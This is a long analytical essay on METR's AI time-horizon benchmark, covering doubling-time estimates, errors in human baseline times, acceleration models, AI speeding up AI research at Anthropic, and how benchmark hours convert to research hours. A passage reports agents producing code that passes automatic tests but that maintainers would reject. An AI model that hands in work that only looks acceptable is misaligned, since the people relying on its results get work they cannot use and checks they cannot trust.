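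The November figure of 27 hours also doesn't continue the older series. METR put the current doubling time at about 3.6 months. At that rate, the 12 hours that Claude Opus 4.6 reached in February would have grown to almost 70 hours by November. Either the new tasks are harder than old ones of the same nominal length, or 12 hours was too high, or both. Plotting the two figures on the same line therefore gives a misleadingly slow rate of growth.

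METR's figures cover only public models. A company's unreleased models may have longer horizons, so a government using these figures to judge what is happening inside that company should treat them as somewhat out of date.

Taken at face value, 27 hours is slightly longer than the highest estimate for a variation (25 hours) and about half the lowest estimate for a small-scale test (50 hours).

### Errors in the hours

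The March note on modeling assumptions estimated how much several choices could change the 50% horizon of a recent model:

| Source of error | Possible change in the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Which tasks the set happens to include | Often a factor of two in either direction |
| Shape of the fitted curve | Down by up to 35% |
| Leaving out tasks whose contents are public | Usually 5–10%; down 40% for Claude Opus 4.6 |
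| Noise in baseline times | Down by about 30%, but anywhere from 0% to 60% is plausible |

METR considers the choice of tasks the most important of these, and it is the one that METR's confidence intervals already reflect. A few tasks can make a large difference. Removing the public tasks cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because the model had done so well on RE-Bench. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores were legitimate.

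METR has also made at least one outright mistake. Until March 3, 2026, its fitting procedure penalized steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too flat. Correcting this shortened recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

#### Long tasks with estimated times

The baseline times are weakest for the longest tasks, which now matter most. Fithian and Nguyen report that 29% of the tasks in version 1.1 use an expert's estimate instead of timed attempts. Of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, METR had successfully timed people on only five. Timing these tasks is difficult because several skilled people would have to spend days on each one, and some would fail.

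METR checked the accuracy of the estimates on tasks that also had real timings. It calculated that 80% of the estimates fall within a factor of four of the true time. Individual timed attempts aren't much more accurate, with 80% within a factor of about three, but averaging several attempts reduces the error.

Random errors of this size probably make the longest baseline times too high on average, since a task can rank among the longest partly because someone overestimated it. This would inflate the horizons of the strongest models, which is why METR's correction for noise is downward. As a rough check, METR capped every baseline time at eight hours. Recent models' 50% horizons fell by only 10–15%, and some stayed above eight hours, so large overestimates of a few very long tasks can't explain the whole result.

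The November tasks may have the same problem, since Newsroom America also describes their lengths as estimated. A task that takes weeks is even harder to time than one that takes a day.

#### The November 2026 reanalysis

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous forum author ErnestScribbler (2026), tested the baseline times in more detail. It accounted for the uncertainty from tasks with few or no successful human attempts, which widened the confidence intervals on the final horizons by a modest 14%.

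A systematic error would distort the horizons far more. People differ widely in how long they take on the same task. If METR's baseliners as a group were slower or faster than the people they are meant to represent, by about as much as individuals typically differ, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3. If the same factor applied to the November result of 27 hours, the true horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. The low end is close to the middle estimate for a variation, and the high end is within the range for a small-scale test.

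The reanalysis also counted failed human attempts, which METR's method leaves out. In the earlier example, one person gave up after ten hours on a task that three others finished in 4, 8 and 16 hours. That failure is evidence that the task is harder than the eight-hour estimate suggests. Including failures raised model horizons by 28–47%. METR's correction for noise lowers them by a similar amount, so the two might roughly offset each other, though nobody seems to have tried both at once.

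Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation that ErnestScribbler tried, because the formula depends only on the ratio $t/h$. If every baseline time is 2.3 times too long, every horizon is also 2.3 times too long, and the ratio between any two models' horizons stays the same. An error of that size would still move a crossing date by 1.2 doubling times.

ErnestScribbler could not test one exception without more data from METR. If METR assigned its strongest people to its hardest tasks, the baseline times for those tasks would be too short compared with the rest. The strongest models' horizons would then be underestimated, and the true growth would be faster than the chart shows.

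### Equal ratios, unequal steps

METR's chart uses a logarithmic scale, so an increase from 3 minutes to 30 minutes looks as large as one from 30 minutes to five hours. Fithian and Nguyen asked whether the two steps are equally hard for AI.

Fithian and Nguyen used item-response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each student together from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In their study, the students were 26 AI models and the questions were METR's 228 tasks. They then compared each task's estimated difficulty with its baseline time. METR's curve is based on the assumption that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of time. Fithian and Nguyen allowed the relationship to curve, and their model predicted held-out results better than the straight-line model on all 12 of their measures.

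The line was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A 20-minute task is hardly more difficult for an AI than a 3-minute one, so a small improvement could raise a model's time horizon from 2 minutes to 30. A jump from 4 minutes to 15 on METR's chart may therefore represent very little progress. Going from 30 minutes to five hours takes a much larger improvement.

This barely affects today's readings. The corrections mostly affect models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the GPT-4 generation, and the different curves nearly coincide for the strongest models. The straight line is also a decent approximation overall. *BRIDGE* (2026), which estimated task difficulty in a similar way, found that the logarithm of human time accounted for 81% of the variation in difficulty across METR's tasks, although a relationship that strong can still have a flat stretch.

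The flat stretch matters more for extrapolation. The longest task in the data takes 30 hours, while the middle estimates for a small-scale test and a main-run improvement are 120 and 775 hours. Fithian and Nguyen see no reason in advance why longer tasks should stay on the same line. The line could flatten again if much of a 120-hour experiment is more of the same kind of work as a 40-hour one, since an agent that can do the shorter one would then soon manage the longer one. Or it could steepen if long projects depend on abilities that short tasks hardly use, such as noticing in the third week that an assumption from the first was wrong. The crossing date could therefore come well before or well after the one a straight line gives.

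Fithian and Nguyen also found that, after rescaling, METR's published horizons match their own ability scores for the same models almost exactly, and match their own corrected horizons less closely. METR's chart may therefore track a general ability that has risen steadily, converted into hours by the straight-line assumption. If so, that ability could well keep rising steadily while the conversion into hours becomes inaccurate beyond the range of the tasks.

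Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has consistent units. One more degree Celsius on a thermometer always means the same amount of extra heat, but a small gain on a benchmark might reflect a huge gain in real ability, and a large gain might reflect a trivial one. Benchmarks can usually rank models correctly, but they can't show how much better one is than another, so questions such as whether AI is improving exponentially or slowing down have no clear answer.

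The objection is strong against claims that AI has become "twice as capable" because its horizon has doubled, but weaker against estimates of a crossing date, which only require knowing when agents can do tasks of a given length. Whether an agent can complete a 120-hour experiment doesn't depend on whether the last doubling was a bigger improvement than the one before.

A projection still assumes that the line on the chart stays straight, and Lewis's argument removes one reason to expect that. If equal distances on the chart don't represent equal improvements, steady progress in AI need not produce steady doublings. The case for extrapolating then rests on the doublings having been fairly regular so far. That regularity is a real finding, because METR's curve fitting doesn't use release dates and so could not have created it. But Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between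 trajectories*, fitted four reasonable growth models to the version 1.1 data and found that they matched the past about equally well, while their forecasts differed widely.

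## How fast the horizon is growing, and whether the rate will hold

Published doubling times for METR's benchmark range from about three to seven months, mostly because the estimates cover different years and tasks. Forecasters disagree more about whether the doubling time will stay the same, shorten or lengthen, because there is some evidence for each.

### Doubling times since 2019

In March 2025, METR reported that the best 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. (Its later tables give 196 days, or about six and a half months.) METR added that the doubling time might have shortened to three to five months in 2024. But according to *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, only six data points supported the faster rate.

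Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025 up to August, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 historically. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that growth would be much faster, with horizons reaching eight hours by then, and took the actual figures as a sign that progress was only somewhat above trend.

Version 1.1 of METR's task set, from January 2026, shortened the estimated doubling time again, to 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Moss reanalyzed the same data in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* and also found 131 days (4.3 months). In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported about 3.6 months.

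| Estimate | Models and tasks | Doubling time (months) | 95% interval (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | 2019–2025, original set | 6.4 | 5.3–7.3 |
| Greenblatt | 2024 only, original set | 6.1 | |
| Greenblatt | 2025 up to August, original set | 4.4 | |
| METR | Since 2023, original set | 5.4 | 4.2–6.9 |
| METR | Since 2023, version 1.1 | 4.3 | 3.5–5.3 |
| METR | Since 2024, original set | 3.6 | |
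| METR | Since 2024, version 1.1 | 2.9 | |
| Moss | Version 1.1 | 4.3 | 3.7–5.1 |
| Kinniment and colleagues | November 2026, harder tasks | 3.6 | |

The latest estimate of the doubling time equals METR's estimate for models since 2024 on the original tasks, and is longer than the one for the same period on version 1.1. The published doubling times therefore show that growth sped up around 2024, but not that it has kept speeding up.

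### How the choice of data moves the estimate

On version 1.1, starting the trend line in 2024 instead of 2023 shortens the doubling time by about a third. A later start better reflects the current rate but leaves fewer models to estimate it from. METR normally fits its trend only to models that beat every earlier one, and version 1.1 had just 11 of those.

Over short periods, uncertainty in one measurement can greatly change the estimated growth rate. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12 hours. Those two figures imply a doubling every two months. But if the newer model's horizon was 7 hours 11 minutes, METR's estimate excluding the public tasks, the doubling time is nearly five months.

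The selection of models also affects the early part of the trend. METR re-tested only 14 of its 33 models on version 1.1. It did not re-test GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which would have needed major changes to the software that runs the agents. Any version 1.1 trend that goes back to 2019 therefore relies on the original task set for its first data points.

The estimated doubling time also depends on the tasks. Moving to version 1.1 cut it from 5.4 months to 4.3 for models since 2023. ErnestScribbler found that errors in the baseline times hardly affect doubling times.

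On version 1.1, the horizon grew from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 60 minutes for Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2025, doubling every 5.7 months. It then doubled every 3.7 months, reaching 320 minutes with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. This speed-up is probably real, and the doubling times may even understate it. Fithian found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so horizons grow easily in that range, but the faster doublings came above it, where each one takes a bigger improvement.

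A doubling time of 3.6 months seems the best single value for a projection that starts now. Reasonable alternatives range from 2.9 months, if the version 1.1 trend since 2024 is right, to 6.4 months, if growth returns to its long-run average. Ten doublings, which multiply the horizon by about a thousand, would take 36 months at the central rate, 29 months at the fastest and 64 months at the slowest.

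All of these rates apply to tasks whose results a program can check. Newsroom America reports that, in its November update, METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Naam reports that the length of tasks OpenAI's agents can complete for the company's researchers grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend implies. Research work might therefore have a longer doubling time than the benchmark tasks, as well as a shorter horizon.

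### Steady exponential growth

If the doubling time $d$ stays constant, a horizon that starts at $H_0$ reaches

$$H(t) = H_0 \times 2^{t/d}$$

after $t$ months. METR's paper of March 2025 compared this curve with two others. A linear trend adds the same number of minutes every year, and a hyperbolic trend grows ever faster until it becomes infinite on a particular date. METR says that the exponential was a much better fit than either for models released between early 2019 and March 2025.

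Later measurements show why a linear trend fails. A straight line through GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 predicts a best horizon of about 80 minutes in November 2025, while an exponential through the same two points predicts about three hours. The measured value was more than five hours, so even the exponential prediction was too low.

METR's comparison can't show whether growth has accelerated, because it ended just as the faster period was beginning. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight curves on data that included the version 1.1 horizons. It fitted each curve to the earlier models, checked how well the curve predicted the next six months, then added another model and repeated the test.

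Epoch AI found that two separate trends, one for reasoning models and one for all other models, best described three of the four capability measures it examined, including METR's horizons. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, jumped ahead once and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Both trends are straight lines on a logarithmic chart of horizons, so in this description growth switches from one exponential to a steeper one. Unlike continuous acceleration, this pattern would allow the new rate to hold for years. But several continuously accelerating curves fit individual measures nearly as well, and Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

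The fourth measure, based on the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get five attempts to submit working code and cannot use external tools. Epoch AI suggests that companies have not aimed recent training at such restricted conditions, although Epoch AI had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The other three measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check and companies have concentrated their efforts.

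### If each doubling is shorter than the last

Suppose that the first doubling takes $d$ months and that each one after it takes a fraction $r$ of the time of the one before. The first $n$ doublings then take

$$T_n = d\,\frac{1 - r^n}{1 - r}$$

months in total. If $r$ is less than one, the total can never exceed $d/(1-r)$, however many doublings there are. With a first doubling of 3.6 months and each later one 10% shorter, the limit is 3.6/0.1, or 36 months. On this curve, the horizon would pass every finite length within three years.

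| Doublings | Horizon multiplied by | Months at a steady rate | Months if each doubling is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 7.2 | 6.8 |
| 5 | 32 | 18 | 14.7 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 36 | 23.4 |
| 20 | about a million | 72 | 31.6 |

The curves for steady and accelerating growth stay close together for a long time. Five doublings would take the horizon from 27 hours to 864, which is more than the middle estimate for a main-run improvement, and acceleration would bring that forward by only about three months. Acceleration would matter more if research required a benchmark horizon much longer than the research cycle.

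The limit depends heavily on $r$, which nobody has measured well. If each doubling were 5% shorter than the last instead of 10%, the limit would be 72 months, and if each were 20% shorter, it would be 18 months. Moss tried fitting a curve that becomes infinite on a particular date, but the data barely moved that date from Moss's starting assumption. Among the curves Moss could fit, the choice mattered most for distant thresholds. The average date for a one-month horizon was September 2028 with steady growth and November 2027 with one of the accelerating curves. For a horizon of 125 years, the same two curves differed by more than two and a half years.

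An infinite horizon could mean that length no longer determines whether a task is too hard for an agent. People don't have infinite 50% horizons either, and about half of the human attempts at METR's longer tasks failed. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* argues that holding agents to the same success rate at every length therefore understates how fast they are approaching human ability. Its statistical analysis put agents level with people on software tasks in early 2026, or late 2026 with a stronger human comparison group. The argument is reasonable for comparing agents with people, but less relevant to a crossing date. A government that wants to know when agents can complete a research cycle in half of their attempts needs the fixed success rate, even if many people would fail the same cycle.

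### Why the growth could slow down

Much of the recent speed-up seems to have come from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from whether it succeeded. *METR Time Horizons* argues that the gains from expanding reinforcement learning must fade, because at first it used only a small share of the computing power that companies spend on training.

If reinforcement learning uses 1% of a company's training compute, the company can multiply that amount by ten while raising the total by only 9%. Once reinforcement learning uses half, another tenfold increase would require 5.5 times the total. From then on, it can grow only about as fast as total training compute. The post cites research that found that training compute has historically grown three- to fourfold a year, and that time horizons grew at a similar pace. It therefore forecast that the doubling time would return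 to seven months in 2026 or 2027, which would mean horizons growing about 3.3-fold a year instead of tenfold.

Commenters on the post said that the 80% horizon seemed to have returned to its earlier, slower growth after OpenAI's o3 model, although it stayed above the old trend line. This would fit a one-time boost from reinforcement learning. However, METR describes the trends in the 50% and 80% horizons as very similar, and a handful of models is weak evidence that they have diverged.

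The November doubling time of 3.6 months is evidence against a slowdown in 2026, but the forecast allowed until 2027 for one to appear. The argument for a slowdown covers only gains from spending more on reinforcement learning, so a company could keep up the pace by using the same compute better or by finding another method that starts out just as cheap. Similarly, according to the post, reinforcement learning produced about two years' worth of extra progress without compute having to grow faster than before.

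Growth could also slow later if money runs short. In the same post's forecast, continuing to expand training compute at the current pace after 2030 would cost trillions of dollars. Without that money, progress would depend more on making models and chips efficient, which would be slower according to the forecast.

Past data are little help in predicting when any of this might happen. METR didn't fit an S-shaped curve, which grows exponentially at first and then levels off, because nothing in the data suggests that growth is slowing and because, before the curve starts to bend, tiny differences in the measurements lead to very different estimates of its ceiling. That sensitivity also means that smooth exponential growth so far is only weak evidence against a slowdown next year.

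### Is AI already speeding up its own development?

The most plausible cause of continuous acceleration would be AI helping companies build better AI. METR's assessment of Anthropic is the most detailed outside examination of whether this is happening. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment for eleven weeks, ending in late October 2026. They interviewed around fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use.

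METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, this index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the index gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

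METR got only 1.4 when it included models from all developers. It offers two explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case its true acceleration would be smaller than the headline figure, or Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other factors probably helped start it in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help.

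Because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, outsiders can't check how METR separated the effect of AI from other factors. Anthropic's own figures are consistent with METR's. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the company publicly described the speed-up in August as "not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version of its report gave a central estimate just below two. But METR and Anthropic used largely the same internal data, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

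If progress at Anthropic doubled in speed and its models' time horizons followed, the doubling time of those horizons should have roughly halved. METR's public measurements don't show such a change, since a doubling time of 3.6 months is no shorter than the one since 2024. One reason may be that a trend line reacts slowly to recent changes, especially when the tasks change too. Another is that some of the evidence for the speedup comes from unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026) acknowledges in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit a single jump with Claude Mythos followed by progress at the old rate, but thinks Anthropic's internal models rule this out.

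METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a small experiment that outsiders can examine. Participants spent eight hours making a training script run faster, each with the help of a randomly assigned model. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than asking researchers how much AI helps them. But the experiment was a pilot with a single task, and AI does best at checkable work like making a script faster.

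#### Cotra's estimate of the effect on researchers

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. (Cotra did not take part in METR's assessment or see the redacted evidence.)

A model's capability depends partly on training compute and partly on software (algorithms and architectures). If compute grows no faster than before, software has to supply the whole speed-up. For example, if software used to provide half of the growth, it must now improve three times as fast for the overall growth rate to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty.

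Improving software in turn takes both researchers' labor and compute for experiments. Cotra treats the two as equally important, which makes research output proportional to the square root of each:

$$\text{research output} \propto \sqrt{\text{labor} \times \text{experiment compute}}$$

Without extra compute, producing two to three times the output requires four to nine times the labor. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra raises the labor estimate to about ten times, equivalent to every researcher doing ten days of work each day.

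Anthropic employees informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to the calculated figure. This is weak support, because people have badly misjudged AI's effect on their own work in the past. The calculation also depends heavily on its starting figure. If overall progress sped up by 1.4 times instead of two, and half of progress previously came from software, the same calculation gives a labor increase of only about three times, before accounting for ideas becoming harder to find.

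Cotra's larger worry is that the effect could compound. Cotra says a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That would require far faster growth than anything in METR's public chart, so if the extrapolation is right, signs of it should appear in the chart fairly soon.

#### Where computing could limit the effect

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two conclusions that people might draw from METR's assessment. One is that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than expected, which Davidson accepts. The other is that progress would then keep accelerating by itself. Davidson is much less sure of this, because it depends on three links in a loop:

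- More capable models have to add research labor. Davidson now thinks this link is much stronger than before, since a moderate rise in capability seems to have brought a large increase in labor.
- The extra labor has to raise total research effort, even if compute for experiments doesn't grow any faster. This is where a shortage of computing would have its effect.
- The extra effort has to produce more capable models. Davidson thinks this link is slightly stronger than before, because some recent progress seems to have come from improvements simply being easier to find.

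On the strictest view of the second link, research moves only as fast as its scarcest input allows, so more labor without more compute would achieve almost nothing. Davidson thinks the recent doubling rules this view out, since labor accelerated and compute did not. But a compute shortage could still appear later. Agents might first get more out of the same computers by eliminating badly designed experiments and idle time. After that, more labor could only help choose between experiments that the company lacked the compute to run.

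Some algorithms may also work only at larger scales, in which case researchers couldn't find them without larger training runs. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. This supports extrapolating the trend, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it, and a year is short compared with the range of possible crossing dates.

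Davidson concludes that self-sustaining acceleration "could go either way", but expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times as fast even without it. Applied directly to the current doubling time of 3.6 months, that speed-up would mean a doubling every 1.2 to 1.8 months. But the models used to estimate the 3.6 months came from companies that were already using AI in their research, so the estimate probably includes part of the speed-up. A forecaster who halves it because AI has already doubled the pace of research risks counting the same acceleration twice.

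## Whether a benchmark hour equals a research hour

Predicting when AI time horizons will reach the length of a research cycle requires knowing how METR's hours convert to research hours, as well as how fast METR's time horizon is growing. METR times outsiders on self-contained problems, while the cycle length counts the hours of researchers who know the company's code and have to work out for themselves what a good result looks like. If five METR hours equal one research hour, an agent with a 50-hour horizon on METR's tasks has a ten-hour horizon on research.

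A constant conversion factor delays the crossing date by a fixed amount. At the current doubling time of 3.6 months, a factor of ten would add about a year. If the factor grows, research horizons are doubling more slowly than benchmark horizons, and the delay keeps getting longer.

### People who already know the code

METR used a small set of real coding issues from its own software to measure the effect of familiarity with the code. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix the issues as the METR staff who maintained the code. AI agents did about as well as the contractors' times predicted, and worse than the maintainers' times predicted. So if an issue takes a maintainer half an hour and a contractor five hours, it will probably be about as hard for an agent as METR's other five-hour tasks.

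Applying those ratios directly would reduce the November horizon of 27 hours to between 1.5 and 5.4 hours of an experienced employee's work. That is near the lowest estimate for a variation, four hours.

The ratio is probably smaller for a whole experiment, because an outsider has to learn the code only once. Suppose this takes 40 hours. A variation that takes an insider 10 hours would take the outsider 50, five times as long. A small-scale test that takes an insider 120 hours would take the outsider 160, only a third longer. But insiders also know things that an outsider can't learn in a week, such as which of the company's past results turned out to be wrong, so this calculation probably understates their advantage on long projects.

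METR's results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real fixes to open-source software, are what one would expect if the time needed to learn the code is roughly fixed. Its task lengths are estimates for engineers who already know the code. For models released in 2024, horizons doubled about every 70 days on SWE-bench Verified and every 143 days on METR's own tasks. METR suggests that the estimates may fall furthest below contractors' times on the easier tasks. For example, if learning the code takes two hours, a contractor's three-hour and six-hour jobs would take a maintainer one hour and four hours. An agent that moved from the shorter job to the longer one would double its horizon once in contractor time and twice in maintainer time. The part of the conversion factor that comes from context might therefore shrink as horizons grow, although the two benchmarks also differ in other ways.

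Companies could also deliberately give AI agents more of the context their employees have. An agent starts out less like a contractor if it can search years of internal documents, code and discussions, or if the company has trained the model on them. This improvement would hardly affect scores on METR's tasks, which contain little context to use. In this respect, the benchmark could understate progress on real research.

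### Clear instructions and messy problems

METR's tasks specify what counts as success, which research questions often don't. To find out how much such differences matter, METR rated its HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, including limited resources, novelty and an environment that changes during the work. Among tasks of similar length, agents did worse on the messier ones. But their performance improved at a similar rate on the messier and cleaner halves of the tasks, and METR found no sign of a plateau on the messier half.

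This suggests that messiness raises the conversion factor but doesn't make it grow over time. The evidence is limited, though, because even METR's messiest tasks are self-contained and scored automatically. METR says its checks don't rule out meaningfully slower progress on the work needed to automate software engineers' jobs, and the same caution applies to research.

METR also read 63 failed runs by two older OpenAI models, GPT-4 and o1. The later model, o1, rarely repeated actions that had already failed, which GPT-4 often did, but half of o1's failures came from giving up too early. Agents still struggled when they got no clear feedback or had to look for relevant information. In June 2026, Claude Mythos 5 had similar trouble with an open-ended research task that METR gave it. It chose poorly which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritize.

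Nobody seems to know which properties of research tasks to rate in order to correct the horizon for messiness. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* used METR's transcripts to test several explanations for why agents are much better at some kinds of task than others, and found little or no support for any of them. The author mostly attributes this to the limits of the analysis and the data, but also became more doubtful that simple, measurable properties can describe the pattern.

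### Work that passes the tests

Automatic tests can check whether code works, but often not whether anyone would want to use it. METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared automatic scoring with a fuller judgment of agents' work on 18 tasks, drawn from real issues in two large open-source projects. The agents often wrote code that worked but that nobody could easily use as it was, because it lacked adequate tests, broke formatting rules or was poorly written. Missing context is unlikely to explain this, since the projects' discussions are all public and METR checked by hand that the issues required no private knowledge. The sample is too small to give reliable percentages.

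Agents have improved since early 2025, but the problem remains. METR's *Notes* describes a March 2026 follow-up, which found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the test-passing SWE-bench Verified solutions written by recent agents.

Rejections on this scale can sharply shorten a time horizon or eliminate it. If an agent has a 27-hour horizon and a slope of 1, and reviewers accept 80% of its passing work at every task length, its 50% horizon for acceptable work is about 16 hours. If they accept only half, it has no 50% horizon, because even on very short tasks that it always passes, its work would be acceptable only half the time.

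That calculation understates what agents can do in ordinary use. Maintainers reject some human work too, and an agent that gets a reviewer's comments can often add the missing tests. How good the code needs to be also depends on the experiment. Untidy code may be fine for a small-scale test that nobody will run again, but a company would want better code for its flagship training run.

In research, a wrong result that looks right is more dangerous than an obvious failure. A program can confirm that a training run finished and produced a higher arithmetic score, but it may not detect that test questions had leaked into the worked solutions used for training.

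Automatic scoring also influences what models learn, because companies use reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. Almost any automatically scored benchmark task could serve as training material. In METR's January note on the measure's limits, Thomas Kwa, one of the time-horizon paper's lead authors, says this makes it hard to build benchmarks that don't overestimate real-world ability. To avoid that, METR would have to make its tasks more realistic than the companies' own training tasks. METR also mostly builds tasks that models can't do yet but may do in a year or two, which could favor skills that are about to improve.

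If training explains part of the trend, AI may improve more slowly at research that is slow to check. Epoch AI warns that the acceleration it found may not extend to work that is harder to verify. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes a common version of this argument, that training tricks won't teach a model research taste because nobody learns for a long time whether a research idea was important, and even peer review often can't tell. The argument is stronger for choosing a research direction than for running one experiment. A small model's error on unseen text can be measured as soon as training ends, and a company can have agents improve such numbers directly.

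### How much horizons differ between fields

Even among benchmarks, horizons vary enormously with the kind of work. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025), METR took public scores on nine existing benchmarks, measured or estimated how long each task would take a person, and fitted curves like those it fits to its own tasks. When a benchmark had only an overall score, METR had to assume how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, which made the result less certain.

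| Kind of work | 50% horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, math contests, science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2–6 months |
| Using a computer through its visual interface | 40–100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Measured by a different method | About 20 months |
| Answering questions about videos | No meaningful horizon | |

All the horizons METR could measure were consistent with exponential or slightly faster growth. This supports extending the trend beyond METR's own tasks, but only to other benchmarks. METR expects benchmarks to be easier than real work in the same field, and says it doesn't know how large the gap is or whether it grows.

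Most experiments run through code and typed commands, so the short horizons for visual computer use matter less for research than they might seem to. Inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75% of the failures in OSWorld, one of the computer-use benchmarks. It would matter more if some skill essential to research had a similarly short horizon. An agent that can write code for 27-hour tasks but can interpret only the simplest surprising results will still need help in many cycles. METR similarly argues that the date when AI research is fully automated probably depends on progress in the last skills to be automated.

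For some work, length is the wrong measure of difficulty. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes, a small drop given how much longer the videos were. The price of a freelance programming job should roughly track working time, but on a benchmark of such jobs, price had no significant relationship with o1's success, and Kwa still doesn't know why.

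Research decisions may have the same problem. Deciding whether to drop an idea might take an hour but be harder for an agent than 20 hours of programming. A longer horizon on programming tasks would then be very weak evidence that the agent could make the decision.

### METR's judgment tasks

METR's evaluations now include some tasks that depend on judgment. In September 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.1 on Sunlight, which requires an agent to do open-ended research and write a report, and on Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, a test of conceptual reasoning. Later that month, METR (2026) also gave the conceptual test to Claude Opus 5.5.

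The November update by Kinniment and colleagues added judgment tasks to METR's regular reporting. Models designed evaluations for METR's staff to score. They also scored philosophical arguments, and did worse at this than people.

Press accounts differ on how good the evaluation designs were. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of them useful, while Faisal reports that none was good enough for METR to use, which is a weaker criticism. Both also quote METR's rating of newer models such as Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. METR's own phrase is the better guide, and it means that the newer models only just reached the threshold. The press accounts are compatible with that rating if a design can meet a minimum standard without being one that researchers would adopt.

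Designing evaluations is close to what the arithmetic team does when it chooses how to test its models. Scoring philosophical arguments is further from machine learning, but analyzing an experiment also involves deciding, without an answer key, whether a conclusion follows.

Neither task gives a time horizon or doubling time. A move from below the bar to slightly above it shows progress, but not how many hours of research the models could replace. METR has only a few judgment tasks, and its researcher Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify work to remain difficult to establish. Computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative evaluations but said much more work was needed.

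METR's overall assessment of automation is also more cautious than one might expect from the time-horizon chart. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be substantially better than Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, based mainly on a contest to train a small language model quickly and on information from Anthropic. But it thought, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

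### The case against the graph

Some critics think the measure is too flawed for any conversion factor to fix. In *Against the METR graph*, published by the newsletter Transformer, Witkin argues that METR's results support no meaningful conclusions and that researchers should look elsewhere for better information.

Witkin first questions how realistic METR's tasks are. METR acknowledges that they involve no other agents and rarely limit resources or penalize a single mistake. No model in the original study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, and Witkin thinks METR should have made this its main result. But an overall success rate can't separate the effect of messiness from the effect of length, so METR compared tasks of similar length. The 30% figure also covers only models from early 2025 and before, when the best horizon was under two hours.

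Witkin also suspects that models had seen many of the tasks in training. Of the 35 HCAST task families that Witkin could identify in METR's study, eleven had public solutions and another ten were public without solutions. The concern is fair, but contamination is unlikely to explain most of the growth, because removing the public tasks usually changed horizons only slightly. Claude Opus 4.6 was the exception.

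The criticism of METR's human timings is more relevant to the conversion factor. METR found its participants mainly through its employees' professional networks and paid them by the hour, with bonuses for success and speed. Witkin argues that hourly pay rewards slow work, and that METR's task lengths are almost certainly inflated because contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. The task lengths are inflated as estimates of an experienced employee's time, which is what a conversion factor is meant to correct. But agents' success on METR's coding issues matched the contractors' times, so contractor hours seem to be a reasonable measure of how hard a task is for an agent.

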